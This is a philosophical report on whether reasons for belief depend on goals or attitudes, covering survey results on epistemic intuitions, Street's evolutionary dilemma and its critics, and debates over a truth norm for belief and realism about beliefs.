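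Participants first said whether they accepted Kelly's description of the case, which meant agreeing that the woman had reliable information, wasn't interested in the answer, did not prefer a true belief about it to a false one, and had no other goals that a true belief would serve. Most participants, 109 in the first survey and 174 in the second, rejected at least one of these claims. They most often rejected the claim about preference; 69 people in the first survey and 106 in the second said that the woman did prefer true beliefs to false ones.

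Participants then rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One was that the woman ought to believe the claim. Others expressed possible explanations, including Cowie's idea that the goals people should have are what matter. Müller and Díaz also tested Michelle Dyke's proposal that epistemic reasons come from the goals of a person's community. They analysed the answers of 88 and 152 people, keeping those who thought the woman had other relevant goals but excluding anyone who rejected the rest of Kelly's description.

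| Statement | Mean, survey 1 | Correlation with "ought", survey 1 | Mean, survey 2 | Correlation with "ought", survey 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She ought to believe it | 5.50 | | 5.63 | |
| She should prefer, or develop a preference, to follow the information | 4.99 | 0.55 | 4.70 | 0.39 |
| Her community values trust, or following the information | 5.69 | 0.37 | 4.05 | 0.14 (not significant) |
| Ignoring the information can lead to bad decisions later | 4.32 | 0.05 (not significant) | Not asked | |
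| Ignoring it can lead to other, harmful false beliefs | 3.93 | 0.13 (not significant) | Not asked | |
| She ought to follow the information whatever anyone's interests or preferences | 4.39 | 0.38 | 4.82 | 0.27 |

Participants clearly tended to agree that the woman ought to believe the claim. The reported significance tests seem to come from a stricter analysis, since their degrees of freedom match samples of 80 and 127 people, the numbers who accepted all four parts of Kelly's description. But the averages are far enough above the midpoint of 4 that this hardly affects the conclusion.

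When Müller and Díaz considered all the explanations together, only the statement about what the woman should prefer predicted whether participants thought she ought to believe the claim. They take this as support for instrumentalists who appeal to the goals people should have. The wording doesn't justify that conclusion, because an intrinsicalist would also say that people should prefer to follow the available information, but because evidence has authority of its own. In the first survey, the statement included the words "for whatever reason".

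Müller and Díaz recognize this worry. They answer that participants agreed less with the statement expressing the intrinsicalist view, and that the two statements were only moderately correlated. But in the second survey, participants agreed slightly more with the intrinsicalist statement, with an average of 4.82 against 4.70. The two statements also correlated above 0.5 in both surveys, so many participants may not have distinguished them.

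The results are less favourable to Kornblith and Schroeder, if their proposals are meant to describe what people have in mind. Participants were roughly neutral about whether ignoring the information could do harm later, and their answers were almost unrelated to whether they thought the woman ought to believe the claim. This does not count against Sharadin or Willoughby, since a rule of thumb can exist because it is useful even if the people who apply it never think about what it is for. Villagers may avoid a mushroom, for example, without knowing that it is poisonous.

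## Street: reasons for belief depend on the believer's attitudes

Intrinsicalists think that Nancy has a reason to believe her reliable friend, whatever she wants or cares about. Street denies that anyone has such reasons. She first made the case about action. In *A Darwinian dilemma for realist theories of value* (2006), she argues that people who believe in values independent of our attitudes can't explain how those values are related to the evolutionary forces that shaped our value judgements. Critics often responded that the argument must be bad, because it would work just as well against independent reasons for belief. They said that what we have reason to do may depend on us, but that it is crazy to think that what we have reason to believe does. In *Evolution and the Normativity of Epistemic Reasons*, Street replies that reasons for belief depend on our attitudes too.

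### The realism she rejects

A realist, in Street's sense, thinks that at least some facts about what people ought to do or believe do not depend on any of our evaluative attitudes. Berker (2014), in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, lists what Street counts as evaluative attitudes, including desires, approval and disapproval, judgements about reasons, and unreflective tendencies to experience one thing as counting in favour of another. So a realist can say that Nancy has a reason to believe her friend even if what she values, together with all the other facts about her situation, does not imply that she does.

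Street compares the dispute to one in Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. In her tiger example, both sides agree that what tigers eat doesn't depend on us. They disagree only about what makes the diet of past tigers a reason to expect the next tiger to be a carnivore.

Cowie's position in this dispute is less clear than it looks. If Jay has reason to follow the evidence because it serves his goals, his reason depends on an attitude. But we can also ask whether the fact that goals give people reasons depends on anyone's attitudes. Berker thinks Street has to ask this too, because otherwise even a utilitarian who bases all duties on people's preferences would be an anti-realist, and hardly any naturalist would disagree with her. She then has to say that this fact about goals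 depends on attitudes, that the fact that it depends on them does too, and so on without end. Berker doubts that anyone else has defended such a strong view while accepting that there are normative facts. Cowie doesn't need this endless series. He could even agree with realists that goals give people reasons regardless of anyone's attitudes about whether they do.

### Likelihoods and reasons

Street limits her discussion to inductive reasons, like the one about tigers. When somebody says that the past tigers are a reason to expect the next one to be carnivorous, she thinks they could be making either of two claims:

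- **The likelihood claim:** the fact that all tigers so far were carnivorous makes it more likely that the next one will be.
- **The reason claim:** because this fact makes it more likely, the fact is a reason to believe it.

Selim Berker's teaching notes on the article, *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma*, show that a fact can make a claim more likely without giving everyone a reason to believe it. If a man's fingerprints are all over a murder weapon, he is more likely to be the murderer. But this gives Vladimir Putin, who has never heard of the man or the victim, no reason to believe anything about the man. Moreover, nothing makes a claim more likely than its own truth. If whatever makes a claim more likely were a reason to believe it, everybody would have a decisive reason to believe every truth, including those for which nobody has any evidence.

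These examples show that the reason claim needs more careful wording, perhaps with a condition about what information a person has. Berker suggests that Street could accept a better principle and ask whether it, too, holds independently of our attitudes. He isn't sure that this would work, but the rest of her argument doesn't seem to depend on the exact wording.

Street's realist opponents disagree about where the independent normative truth is. Some think the likelihood claim is an ordinary fact and the reason claim is the normative one. Street calls this realism about Cliffordian normativity, after W. K. Clifford, who wrote *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). Hofmann (2020) defends a view with this structure in *Is Evidence Normative?*, arguing that neither a piece of evidence nor the fact that it is evidence for something is a normative fact, although evidence still gives people normative reasons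 for belief. Other realists think the likelihood claim is itself normative, so that in making it we have already stated a reason.

It may seem odd to call a likelihood normative, but a simple calculation shows why someone might. Suppose you have seen 100 tigers, all carnivorous, and know nothing else about tigers. How likely the next one is to be carnivorous depends on what you assumed before you saw any. If you began by treating every possible proportion of carnivores among tigers as equally likely, a rule due to Laplace gives

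(100 + 1) / (100 + 2) ≈ 0.99.

If you began by treating every possible *sequence* of carnivorous and non-carnivorous tigers as equally likely, then after seeing 100 carnivores, the probability that the next tiger is carnivorous is ½. Only two sequences of 101 tigers begin with 100 carnivores, and only one of them ends with another carnivore. On this assumption, observing more tigers would never tell you anything about the next one. Both starting points are mathematically consistent. Someone who thinks the first is right and the second wrong may well mean that people *ought* to start from the first.

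### Ben and the moon

Street's argument also uses her theory of belief, the constitutive takings account. On this account, believers must take whatever they regard as bearing on a proposition's truth as a reason for or against believing it. Street adapts the idea from Nishi Shah, who ties the concept of belief to a standard of correctness, but her requirement applies to the believer, while Shah's applies to the person ascribing the belief.

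She illustrates the account with a man called Ben. He knows that the moon has no water or habitable environment and seems never to have had them. He grants that these facts make it more likely that there is no intelligent life there. But he doesn't regard them as a reason to believe that there is none, because on this question he counts only considerations about what is amusing as reasons. He finds the idea of clever creatures on the moon very funny, so he says, "There is intelligent life on the moon."

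According to the constitutive takings account, Ben does not believe this. His attitude is more like that of a novelist who decides that her hero will be an astronaut. Pointing out how few people become astronauts could not change her mind, because she isn't trying to get anything right.

On this account, people who reason badly can still have beliefs. An astrologer who counts the planets' positions as reasons bearing on whether she will meet someone this week can believe that she will. A father who is sure of his son's innocence may dismiss strong evidence of guilt, but if he feels he has to explain that evidence away, he is treating it as a reason.

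Street's view is harder to apply to young children and animals, since they may have no concept of a reason. Street could answer that taking something as a reason doesn't require a judgement in words. Her list of evaluative attitudes already includes unreflective tendencies to experience facts as counting in favour of something, and a dog that stops waiting at the door when it hears a stranger's footsteps might have such a tendency.

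### The dilemma

Street argues that realists face a serious problem whichever view they take.

| What the realist thinks | The problem |
|---|---|
| The reason claim is an independent truth, and the constitutive takings account is correct | The reason claim turns out to depend on believers' attitudes, so this isn't realism |
| The reason claim is an independent truth, and the constitutive takings account is wrong | It is hard to explain why our evolved judgements about reasons would match independent truths |
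| The likelihood claim is itself an independent normative truth | It is hard to explain why our evolved judgements about likelihoods would match independent truths |

Street uses Ben to argue that a realist can't accept the constitutive takings account. People can be badly wrong about facts that don't depend on them. Someone could be wrong about every tiger and still have beliefs about tigers. But if Ben goes badly wrong about whether evidence counts for or against a claim about the moon, he is, in Street's words, "no longer recognizably someone who believes that P at all". Since nobody can make this mistake about a belief and still have it, she concludes that there is no independent truth here for believers to get wrong.

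That conclusion is open to doubt even if she is right that the mistake is impossible. Perhaps nobody who understands the sentence "If it is raining, it is raining" can believe that it is false. That would be a fact about understanding, but it would hardly show that logic depends on our attitudes. In his notes, Berker also calls this step potentially problematic, but he lets it pass because he thinks the main error comes earlier.

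### Can someone be mistaken about the reason claim?

Berker denies that the constitutive takings account makes it impossible for Ben to be mistaken about the reason claim. To be mistaken about it is to believe that it is false. The reason claim is a different proposition from the claim that there is life on the moon, and Ben may have to do different things to have a belief about each.

Suppose a widely respected philosopher tells Ben that he is wrong, and that facts about the moon's environment do give people reasons for belief. Ben agrees that her opinion makes this claim more likely to be true. If he cares only about which theory of reasons is funniest, the constitutive takings account implies that he has no belief about the theory either. But if he treats her opinion as a real reason to accept the claim, and still rejects it because he thinks some argument he has read is stronger, he meets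 the account's requirement for belief. He then believes, falsely, that the moon's environment gives nobody a reason to believe anything, even though he has no belief about whether anyone lives there.

The same is possible on a larger scale. A philosopher might carefully study the arguments about evidence and conclude that evidence never gives anyone a reason to believe anything. She treats the arguments as reasons in reaching this conclusion, so what she does conflicts with what she thinks. But people often hold theories that conflict with their practice, and the account gives us no grounds for saying that she doesn't really believe her conclusion.

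Street could answer that she was concerned with practice all along. Even this philosopher can't ignore evidence on every subject, because the constitutive takings account implies that anyone who did so would have no beliefs at all. This is true, but a realist can accept it. Nobody can see a tree without having a visual experience, but we don't conclude that trees depend on visual experiences. Similarly, taking evidence as a reason could be how believers respond to reasons that exist regardless of their attitudes. A realist could say that Ben has an excellent reason to believe that the moon is lifeless, and that he has no belief on the subject because he fails to respond to that reason.

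Berker's reply therefore seems to succeed. The constitutive takings account describes the attitudes believers must have, but Street needs a further argument to show that their reasons depend on those attitudes.

### Why would evolved judgements match independent truths?

Her other argument is about how we could know what our reasons are. It has the same structure as her earlier argument about reasons for action, which Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, sets out in detail. Adapted to belief, it goes like this:

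1. Natural selection has had a very large influence on what people regard as reasons for belief.
2. Either this influence has some relation to the realist's independent truths about reasons, or it has none.
3. If it has none, our judgements could match those truths only by luck, and most of them are probably wrong.
4. If it has some relation, the realist has to say that selection tracked the truths. Our ancestors did better because they could recognize what they had independent reason to believe.
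5. This is a scientific hypothesis, and it has a better rival. On what Street calls the adaptive link account, our ancestors did better because their judgements led them to respond to their circumstances in useful ways, whether or not those judgements matched any independent truths.
6. So realists must either give up their realism or accept that we know almost nothing about our reasons.

Street thinks the adaptive link account is better by the usual standards of science, because it is simpler, clearer and explains more. She begins her article with Quine's remark that creatures that are always wrong in their inductions tend to die before they reproduce. Suppose some of our ancestors expected tigers to go on behaving as they always had, and stayed away from them, while others expected nothing in particular. The cautious group left more descendants because tigers were dangerous. To explain this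 we need facts about tigers and about what people expected, but apparently no independent truth about what anyone *ought* to have expected.

If evolution favoured true beliefs about things like tigers, that explains why our expectations about tigers are often true, but not why we are right about reasons. Realists need to explain this too before they can trust evolution to have made us good at following evidence. They can try to connect reasons to true belief by saying that a fact is a reason when it is a reliable guide to the truth. Selection would then have favoured a habit of treating reliable guides as reasons, which is the habit we ought to have.

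This is a good reply, and realists about morality have no reply as straightforward. Street would probably object that "reliable guides are reasons" is another normative truth, so realists still have to explain how we came to know it. Berker reports that Street answers one common objection this way, by treating claims about what makes something a reason as themselves normative.

Both Street and Cowie accuse their opponents of leaving a coincidence unexplained, but they have different coincidences in mind. Cowie asks why the practice that people have reason to follow is also so useful. According to Hopster, Street asks why the judgements that causes like evolution have led us to make are largely true. An answer to Cowie may not answer Street. If truth explains why following the evidence is both useful and something we have reason to do, we can still ask how we found out that truth matters in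 this way.

### How strong is the evolutionary argument?

Berker thinks realists can meet the part of the argument that really depends on evolution. Street asks what caused our judgements to match the independent truths. But she explains why her own theory avoids the problem by saying that we have our reasons in virtue of our attitudes, which doesn't cite a cause either. Berker argues that if she can appeal to what makes something a reason, so can realists, and that the proposal about reliable guides is one way to do so.

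Berker thinks a harder problem remains, which is how to justify relying on our most basic ways of thinking without using them in the justification. This problem is much older than Darwin. He argues that evolution adds little to it and that giving up realism doesn't solve it.

The circularity is especially direct when Street discusses induction, because all our evidence for evolution is inductive. If realists ought to conclude that their judgements about such evidence are worthless, they also lose their grounds for believing in natural selection, and so for accepting the first step of the argument. Street can say that this only makes things worse for realism. But she relies on induction too, and if asked to defend it without using it, she would have no better answer than realists do.

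Guardo finds Street's case for constructivism about epistemic reasons convincing, but notices another gap. The argument makes realists choose between accepting scepticism and giving up realism, and assumes that they will reject scepticism. It would be very unpleasant to learn that there are truths about our reasons that we can't know, but Guardo points out that this unpleasantness isn't obviously evidence that scepticism is false.

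In *Street on evolution and the normativity of epistemic reasons*, Daan Evers similarly argues that neither horn of the dilemma is "very sharp" for realists. He reduces the dilemma to a choice about the nature of belief. Realists who accept a certain account of belief would contradict themselves, and those who reject it would have no scientifically credible explanation of the match. On his statement of the problem, realists have to explain our epistemic *behaviour* as well as our beliefs about reasons. They therefore can't escape it by saying that most people have no opinions about epistemic reasons, because our ancestors' habits of following evidence would need explaining even if nobody had ever thought about such reasons.

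### Two constructivist alternatives

Street's alternative to realism is constructivism. For action, she says that something is a reason for a person if the judgement that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgements about reasons. People can therefore be wrong about their own reasons. Suppose Jay insists that the host's phone call is no reason to stop expecting Sally, but treats reliable reports as reasons for belief on every other subject. He is mistaken about the call by his own standards.

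Street ends her article with two sketches of how to extend this view to belief. Both assume the constitutive takings account.

In one of them, being an agent requires having beliefs, and having beliefs requires treating evidence as a reason. Every agent would therefore already have the attitudes on which epistemic reasons depend, and nobody could escape these reasons by losing interest in the truth.

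In his notes, Berker objects that an agent needs some beliefs, but not a belief about every question. Ben can follow the evidence about trains and lunch while treating the moon as a joke. This sketch therefore doesn't show that Ben has a reason to believe that the moon is lifeless, or that Nancy has a reason to believe anything about Delaware's official beverage.

It also faces an objection from David Enoch, which Flowerree examines in *Epistemic Schmagency?* as a challenge to constructivism about belief. Enoch asks why anyone should care about being an agent rather than a "schmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks the commitments that agents must have. Applied to belief, his question is why we should form beliefs rather than a very similar attitude that evidence constrains a little less strictly. If constructivists reply that beliefs are more useful, they are moving towards Street's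 other sketch.

That sketch comes close to Cowie's view. Practical reasons determine whether someone should have beliefs about a question, and those reasons depend on what that person values. Jay has reason to form a belief about whether Sally is coming because he wants to avoid her. Like Cowie, Street would trace Jay's reason to follow the evidence to the practical value of doing so. But she would also be a constructivist about practical reasons, and Cowie's argument from coincidence doesn't require constructivism.

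Berker expects this version to have the same problems as Kornblith's instrumentalism. *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity* describes two of them. One is explaining why Nancy has a strong reason to believe something as trivial as the size of a dust bunny. The other is that if reasons come from the value of having true beliefs, people would sometimes have reason to believe something against decisive evidence because it would lead them to more truths later. Suppose a collector will open an archive only to visitors who sincerely believe that the earth is flat. A historian could learn thousands of truths there by adopting one false belief, but the archive is no evidence that the earth is flat.

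Street's second sketch can avoid this result because it gives usefulness and evidence separate roles. The historian's goals help determine whether she should have a belief about the shape of the earth. Once she has one, the constitutive takings account determines what she must count as reasons for and against it, and the archive isn't one of them. Similarly, if someone is forming a belief about the dust bunny's size, the strength of her reasons can depend on how good her measurements are, regardless of how much the answer matters to her.

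The sketch is less successful with Max, who had planned to watch the last episode after work. He has practical reasons to avoid forming any belief about how it ends, so the sketch seems to imply that his colleague's shout gives him no reason to believe that the character died. Street would have to say that Max couldn't help forming a belief once he heard the news, and that the evidence then applied to him. That is probably true, but it makes his reason depend on a fact about human psychology.

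### Shannon, who avoids depressing conclusions

Constructivism also allows people with unusual attitudes to have unusual reasons. Guardo imagines Shannon, who thinks she should believe what the evidence makes very likely, except when the conclusion would make her severely depressed. Unlike Ben, she clearly has beliefs, including beliefs about the subjects that depress her. If her reasons depend on her attitudes, and nothing else in her outlook counts against the exception, she has no reason to believe very likely truths that would severely depress her.

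Guardo uses Shannon to argue that two of Street's views conflict. Street has claimed that anyone who makes judgements about reasons is committed to constructivism about practical reasons, because the evolutionary argument is sound from every point of view. But the argument relies on claims about what realists should conclude from certain facts, and on comparing hypotheses by the usual standards of science. If realism would imply that most of Shannon's value judgements are wrong, and this thought would depress her, then by her own standards she needn't draw that conclusion. She might not accept the usual scientific standards either. So on Street's theory of epistemic reasons, the evolutionary argument gives Shannon no reason to abandon realism.

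Guardo thinks Street should give up the claim that everyone is committed to constructivism. She would lose little by doing so, since actual realists do accept the assumptions that Shannon rejects. Shannon is a bigger problem as an example of what constructivism about belief permits. Most of us would say that she has good reasons and is ignoring them, even if her outlook were perfectly consistent. Willoughby said something similar about Max, an imaginary character with only one goal, and attributed our intuitions to a rule of thumb. That explanation is less convincing for Shannon, because she has the usual range of goals and people who avoid depressing conclusions are not rare.

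### Predicting Ben

Berker's objections apply to what Street infers from the constitutive takings account, not to the account itself. If the account is correct, it matters for prediction regardless of whether reasons depend on our attitudes.

Suppose Ben finds the idea of intelligent life on the moon so amusing that he not only talks about it but also saves up for a trip there, composes a greeting for the inhabitants and worries about what present to bring them. His friends can predict nearly all of this by treating him as someone who believes that there is intelligent life on the moon. On Dennett's theory, he does believe it if they can do so reliably and extensively enough. On the constitutive takings account, he doesn't, because he still counts only what is amusing as a reason.

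Ben's friends might discover this by watching him for longer. A new survey of the moon would make no difference to him, but he would drop the project if he heard a better joke about Mars. Dennett could then say that they had simply found a better interpretation, on which Ben wants to amuse himself and knows that the moon is empty. If taking something as a reason is also just a pattern in behaviour, Street's account only adds to what a good interpretation has to predict.

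But there may be more to taking something as a reason than this, such as experiencing it as counting in favour of a belief. In that case, two people could respond to evidence in exactly the same ways while only one took it as a reason, and only that one would have the belief. Jay's staying at home would still be good evidence that he believes Sally will be at the party, and his changing plans when the host rings would be better evidence. But having the belief would partly consist in taking the host's word as a reason, which his friends can only infer from what he does.

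## Whether prediction can supply the norms of belief

Street thinks that believers must take evidence as a reason, but that whether it is a reason depends on their own attitudes. Normativists about belief think that a state is a belief partly because it is subject to a norm, usually a norm of truth. On their view, showing that Jay is a believer also shows that the norm applies to him. If normativists are wrong, someone who accepts both Dennett's theory and Cowie's has to find the norm's source in Jay's goals, which observers ascribe to him to predict his behavior.

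### The truth norm

Cowie and Greenberg state the norm as a truth about the concept of belief: it is correct to believe a proposition if and only if it is true. Krister Bykvist and Anandi Hattiangadi pointed out that if "correct" means that people ought to believe whatever is true, everyone ought to be omniscient. Whiting therefore weakens the norm to a permission, so that you *may* believe a proposition if and only if it is true. Steglich-Petersen does the same for evidence.

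Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss object that such a norm can't guide anybody. Jay must settle whether Sally is coming before he can find out whether he may believe it, and by then he already has a belief. In *There Are No Norms of Belief*, Papineau (2013) opposes normativism but thinks it can survive this objection, because the norm can guide people indirectly, by giving them reason to consult experts or consider alternatives. For example, Jay can check whether his host is reliable before he makes up his mind about Sally.

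Normativists disagree about what the norm belongs to. For Ralph Wedgwood, it belongs to the state of believing. He thinks every kind of attitude with content has its own norm, and that these norms distinguish belief from other attitudes. In *Doxastic Deliberation*, Shah and Velleman (2005) place the norm in the concept of belief. To think of an attitude as a belief is to think of it as regulated for truth and as correct only if true. On their view, thinking about beliefs requires grasping this norm, though a dog could apparently have beliefs without grasping any norm.

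### Asking whether to believe

The main argument for the truth norm starts from how people make up their minds. Suppose Jay asks himself whether to believe that Sally is coming to a party. He can answer only by considering whether she is coming, not how pleasant or convenient the belief would be. Shah and Velleman call this transparency. They think it distinguishes belief from attitudes such as imagining, since Jay can decide to imagine Sally at the party whether or not she will be there.

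Someone who wants to avoid norms might explain transparency by saying that beliefs are states that respond to evidence. But if they respond to nothing else, wishful beliefs are not beliefs at all. And if wishes can influence them too, it is unclear why wishes have no say when we consciously ask what to believe. Cowie and Greenberg summarize the apparent advantage of the truth norm as follows:

| Account of belief | Explains why only truth counts in deliberation? | Allows wishful beliefs? |
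|---|---|---|
| Beliefs respond only to evidence | Yes | No |
| Beliefs respond to evidence among other things | No | Yes |
| The concept of belief includes a norm of truth | Yes | Yes |

The norm seems to serve both purposes because people can violate it. Jay's wishes may influence his beliefs when he isn't thinking about what he believes. But when he asks what to believe, he uses the concept of belief, which includes the standard of truth.

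Cowie and Greenberg reply that recognizing a standard doesn't guarantee that people will try to meet it. Someone who is weak-willed or deeply depressed may judge that an action is right and still not attempt it. To explain transparency, normativists would have to say that this never happens with belief. That is implausible, since Hume judged that he had no reason to believe in an external world but couldn't help believing in it. Some normativists, such as Pascal Engel, allow such cases. But then they have only a general tendency to explain, and we can explain that by saying that beliefs respond mostly to evidence.

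Schnurr (2017), in *The Unruly Mind*, gives an example in which transparency seems to fail during deliberation itself. Percy, an anxious passenger, asks himself whether to believe that his plane won't crash. He concludes from the evidence that it won't, but his anxiety makes him reopen the question again and again. Shah and Velleman also allow exceptions. If someone already half thinks that there is a predator in the shadows, practical considerations may help them decide whether to treat this attitude as a belief or a suspicion.

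Weakening the norm to a permission makes transparency harder to explain. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2019), in *The transparent failure of norms*, argue that a permission is the only plausible norm connecting belief with truth, and that it can't explain transparency. If Jay finds that Sally is coming, the norm merely allows him to believe it, so it seems he could still ask whether the belief would suit him. But once he is sure she is coming, he has nothing left to decide. Transparency is good reason to think that belief is closely connected with evidence, but it doesn't show that a norm makes the connection.

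### Is a false belief always wrong?

Papineau agrees that people often ought to pursue the truth, but denies that any norm is special to belief. Doctors have a moral duty to find out how to cure diseases, but he thinks this duty no more requires a special normativity of belief than the duty to drive carefully requires a special normativity of cars. In other cases the truth has personal value, as historical truths do for someone who has devoted her life to history. Where the truth has no moral, personal or aesthetic value, he sees nothing wrong with a false belief.

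Papineau's example is John, who has an untreatable cancer that runs in his family. John feels well and is confident that he doesn't have it. He never takes the simple test that would prove him wrong, and so avoids a great deal of misery. If this makes no practical difference to anybody, Papineau says, John has done nothing wrong. Those who disagree have to weigh his epistemic failing against the misery he avoids, and it is hard to see how they could measure the failing. If we can't even ask how bad it is, Papineau doubts that it bears on what John ought to do.

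Most people would still call John's belief unjustified. Papineau compares this to calling a chess move the best one. That judgment presupposes that winning is worthwhile. If you don't care about the result and winning would badly distress your opponent, the best move may not be the one you ought to make.

Normativists can answer that nobody chooses to be a believer in the way people choose to play chess. Papineau imagines a community of "schmelievers". Like our beliefs, their cognitive states come from perception, guide their actions and have the function of tracking the truth, but schmelievers have no general norm in favour of truth. They risk going wrong whenever the truth matters for some other reason, but he can't see what else would be wrong with them. Even if human beings can't help matching their beliefs to their evidence, it doesn't follow that they ought to. People can't help blinking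 when something flies at their eyes, but someone who would win a bet by not blinking has no duty to blink.

John is a convenient example because he avoids evidence and never has to ignore any. Papineau notices that all his cases are like this. Max is a harder case because he has already heard his colleague shout that the character died. Papineau's view implies that Max would do nothing wrong by ignoring this if nothing of value were at stake, and Cowie's defenders have to say much the same. But Papineau's argument is strong against normativists in particular, because what believers always do, or can't help doing, doesn't by itself settle what they ought to do.

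### Wishful and delusional beliefs

Some normativists think the norm must guide how a belief forms, not just apply to the believer. Schnurr argues that this lets the worst offenders escape, a problem she calls "lawless deviance".

In one of her cases, Rex hallucinates a dinosaur in the bedroom and believes it is there. Almost everything that produces this conviction is irrational, although Rex reasons sensibly that the dinosaur should still have the wound it got in yesterday's imaginary fight. If a state counts as a belief only when a norm of truth guides its formation to some minimum degree, Rex's conviction probably doesn't qualify. In that case it isn't a belief, so it doesn't violate the norm of belief.

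Another of Schnurr's examples is about prejudice. Mariah and Betty both wrongly conclude that Tom is lying. Mariah, a former detective, relies mainly on his shifty manner and partly on racial bias, while Betty relies mainly on racial bias. Suppose that 80% of what produced Mariah's opinion was relevant to the truth, but only 20% of what produced Betty's. If the threshold for belief lies between these figures, Mariah's opinion counts as a belief and Betty's does not. Mariah's bias then violates the norm, but the norm does not apply to Betty's, which is much worse.

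Normativists can avoid this by saying that Betty is subject to the norm whether or not it influences her. Papineau objects that they are merely asserting what he denies. If the norm need not affect how believers think, normativists still have to explain why it is part of what belief is.

Shah and Velleman can allow for ordinary wishful thinking, because they require only that beliefs respond to evidence to some extent. They can count a father's wishful belief in his son's innocence as a belief and still call it incorrect if it is false. A delusion that hardly responds to evidence may fail even this weaker requirement.

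Papineau has less trouble here because he defines beliefs by their biological function, which is to carry information that helps desires select successful actions. A state can have this function and perform it badly, so he can count Rex and Betty as believers. Dennett can too, if ascribing the beliefs helps predict that Rex will avoid the bedroom and Betty will refuse to trust Tom. On Papineau's view, Betty's belief is wrong because of the harm it does to Tom and others. He would have to say that a delusion that harmed nobody and deprived the deluded person of nothing valuable was not wrong.

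### Do norms require inner causes?

In *Why Should We Be Realists About Beliefs?*, Kozak argues from norms to realism. He assumes only that beliefs can be rational or irrational, not that a norm is part of the nature of belief. He imagines students who believe that 3 > 2 and 2 > 1, but also that 3 < 1. They ought to change their minds, and teachers sometimes get students to do so.

Kozak takes part of his argument from the psychologist Wilhelm Wundt, who held that rules for behaviour need a descriptive basis and that only psychology could provide one for logic. Frege and Husserl attacked Wundt's conclusion that logic is based on psychology, and Kozak doesn't rely on it. He keeps the idea that a rule can bind people only if the facts about them allow it to apply. A law can require drivers to turn left, but not to travel faster than light. His own argument runs roughly as follows:

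1. Norms of rationality apply to human behaviour and help to shape it.
2. They can shape it only if something connects the norms with the behaviour.
3. Beliefs make this connection. For example, a student stops making a fallacious inference because she believes that the rule against it is correct.
4. To make the connection, beliefs must have effects, and it must be possible to tell strictly which belief is which.
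5. So beliefs are real.

He compares this to the argument that we should accept mathematical objects because our best science can't do without them. If the argument about belief succeeds, anyone who wants to keep the norms has to accept that beliefs are distinct causes, not just useful patterns in behaviour. But Posłajko reads the argument as leaving open whether these causes are inner representations or dispositions, so it wouldn't show that Fodor was right about sentences in the brain.

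Posłajko replies by splitting the first step into two claims. He accepts that norms apply to people, in the sense that we can judge their reasoning by them, but denies that people change how they reason by deliberately adopting norms. In his account, we pick up ways of reasoning without intending to. Other people criticize how we reason, and this pressure can gradually improve our habits through processes that aren't intentional either. Kozak's students might come to reason better even if no belief about a rule caused the improvement.

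He also cites the "adoption problem", a dispute about whether anyone can decide to follow a logic, since acting on the decision seems to require already using logic. Suppose a student accepts that whenever one number is greater than a second, and the second is greater than a third, the first is greater than the third. To apply this to 3, 2 and 1, she has to infer something about these numbers from the general rule. If every inference required a belief about another rule, she could never begin. Posłajko concludes only that the influence of norms on behaviour is less obvious than Kozak suggests. But the problem seems to support a stronger objection to Kozak, because it implies that some norms shape reasoning without the reasoner believing that they are correct.

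Posłajko admits that denying that people can intentionally adopt norms of reasoning may be a serious problem. A doctor can apparently decide to stop trusting treatments that haven't passed randomized trials, and Papineau thinks the medical profession can choose whether to adopt such standards. Cases like this are good evidence for Kozak's claim that a rule can change how someone reasons because she understands and accepts it. They don't show that she has a separate state for each belief we would ascribe to her. Someone could accept that people deliberately correct their reasoning and still doubt that beliefs, as we ordinarily ascribe them, are distinct causes.

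### Belief as a commitment

In the issue of Studia Semiotyczne on Posłajko's book, Zawidzki describes a way to have norms without such causes, which comes from the philosopher Robert Brandom. Brandom understands beliefs as commitments in a practice of giving and asking for reasons. If you say that Cleveland is north of Columbus, other people will also hold you to the claim that Columbus is south of Cleveland. On this view, having the belief means occupying this social position, and the community keeps you in it by expecting you to act and speak accordingly.

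As on Curry's account, this pressure helps to make people predictable. But an ascription can survive a failed prediction. Suppose a friend tells you she believes a team will lose, but then bets on it to win. Zawidzki points out that instead of concluding that she never believed it, you could demand that she change her bet or explain herself. A doctor who suspects COVID and gets a negative test has to withdraw the hypothesis, because she can't ask the patient's body to justify the inconsistency.

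Zawidzki doesn't deny that belief ascriptions are partly hypotheses about causes, but he thinks they are more than that. His account therefore departs somewhat from instrumentalism about belief, because predictive success is no longer the only thing that justifies an ascription. The account handles delusions fairly well. Once Rex announces that there is a dinosaur in the bedroom, other people can demand reasons for the claim, however irrational its origin. It is less clear what commitment Rex has if he never tells anyone about the dinosaur.

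The account must also explain what gives the commitments authority. As Zawidzki describes Brandom's view, people ultimately have the commitments that others take them to have. Suppose a community held its members to the predictions in their horoscopes. Someone whose horoscope predicted meeting a stranger on Tuesday would then be committed to believing it, since the neighbours would correct any denial, but this doesn't show that the person *ought* to believe it. Papineau makes the general point that a society can uphold a norm that isn't worth following.

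Cowie's theory could supply what is missing. People ought to keep the commitments of a practice that respects evidence because doing so is useful, and the usefulness of horoscopes is much more doubtful. This combination, which is this report's own suggestion, would allow for epistemic norms without inner causes, but it would face the same exceptions as Cowie's theory.

### Two interpretations, two sets of reasons

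One can also combine Cowie's theory with Dennett's, but then reasons depend on goals, which depend on prediction. This creates a problem that is again this report's own, though it starts from Dennett's admission that Brown and Jones may interpret Ella differently but equally well.

Suppose Ella never opens letters from a clinic that has tested her. Brown thinks she mainly wants peace of mind and is afraid of bad news. Jones thinks she mainly wants to stay healthy but believes the clinic's tests are worthless. Each gets 90 out of 100 predictions about her right, and they make different mistakes. Ella then comes across strong evidence that the tests are reliable. On Jones's interpretation, believing this would help her look after her health, so Cowie's theory gives her a reason to believe it. On Brown's, believing it would only disturb her peace of mind. If neither interpretation is better,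 there seems to be no fact about whether she has this reason.

Interpreters might also make the norm empty by crediting Ella, whenever she ignored some evidence, with a goal that ignoring it served. If they could do this freely, she would never be at fault.

The instrumentalist can answer this second worry: the goals we attribute to a person also have to predict that person's other behavior. If the boy at the lemonade stand gives too much change as often as too little, a secret wish for extra cents can't explain his errors, so they still count as mistakes.

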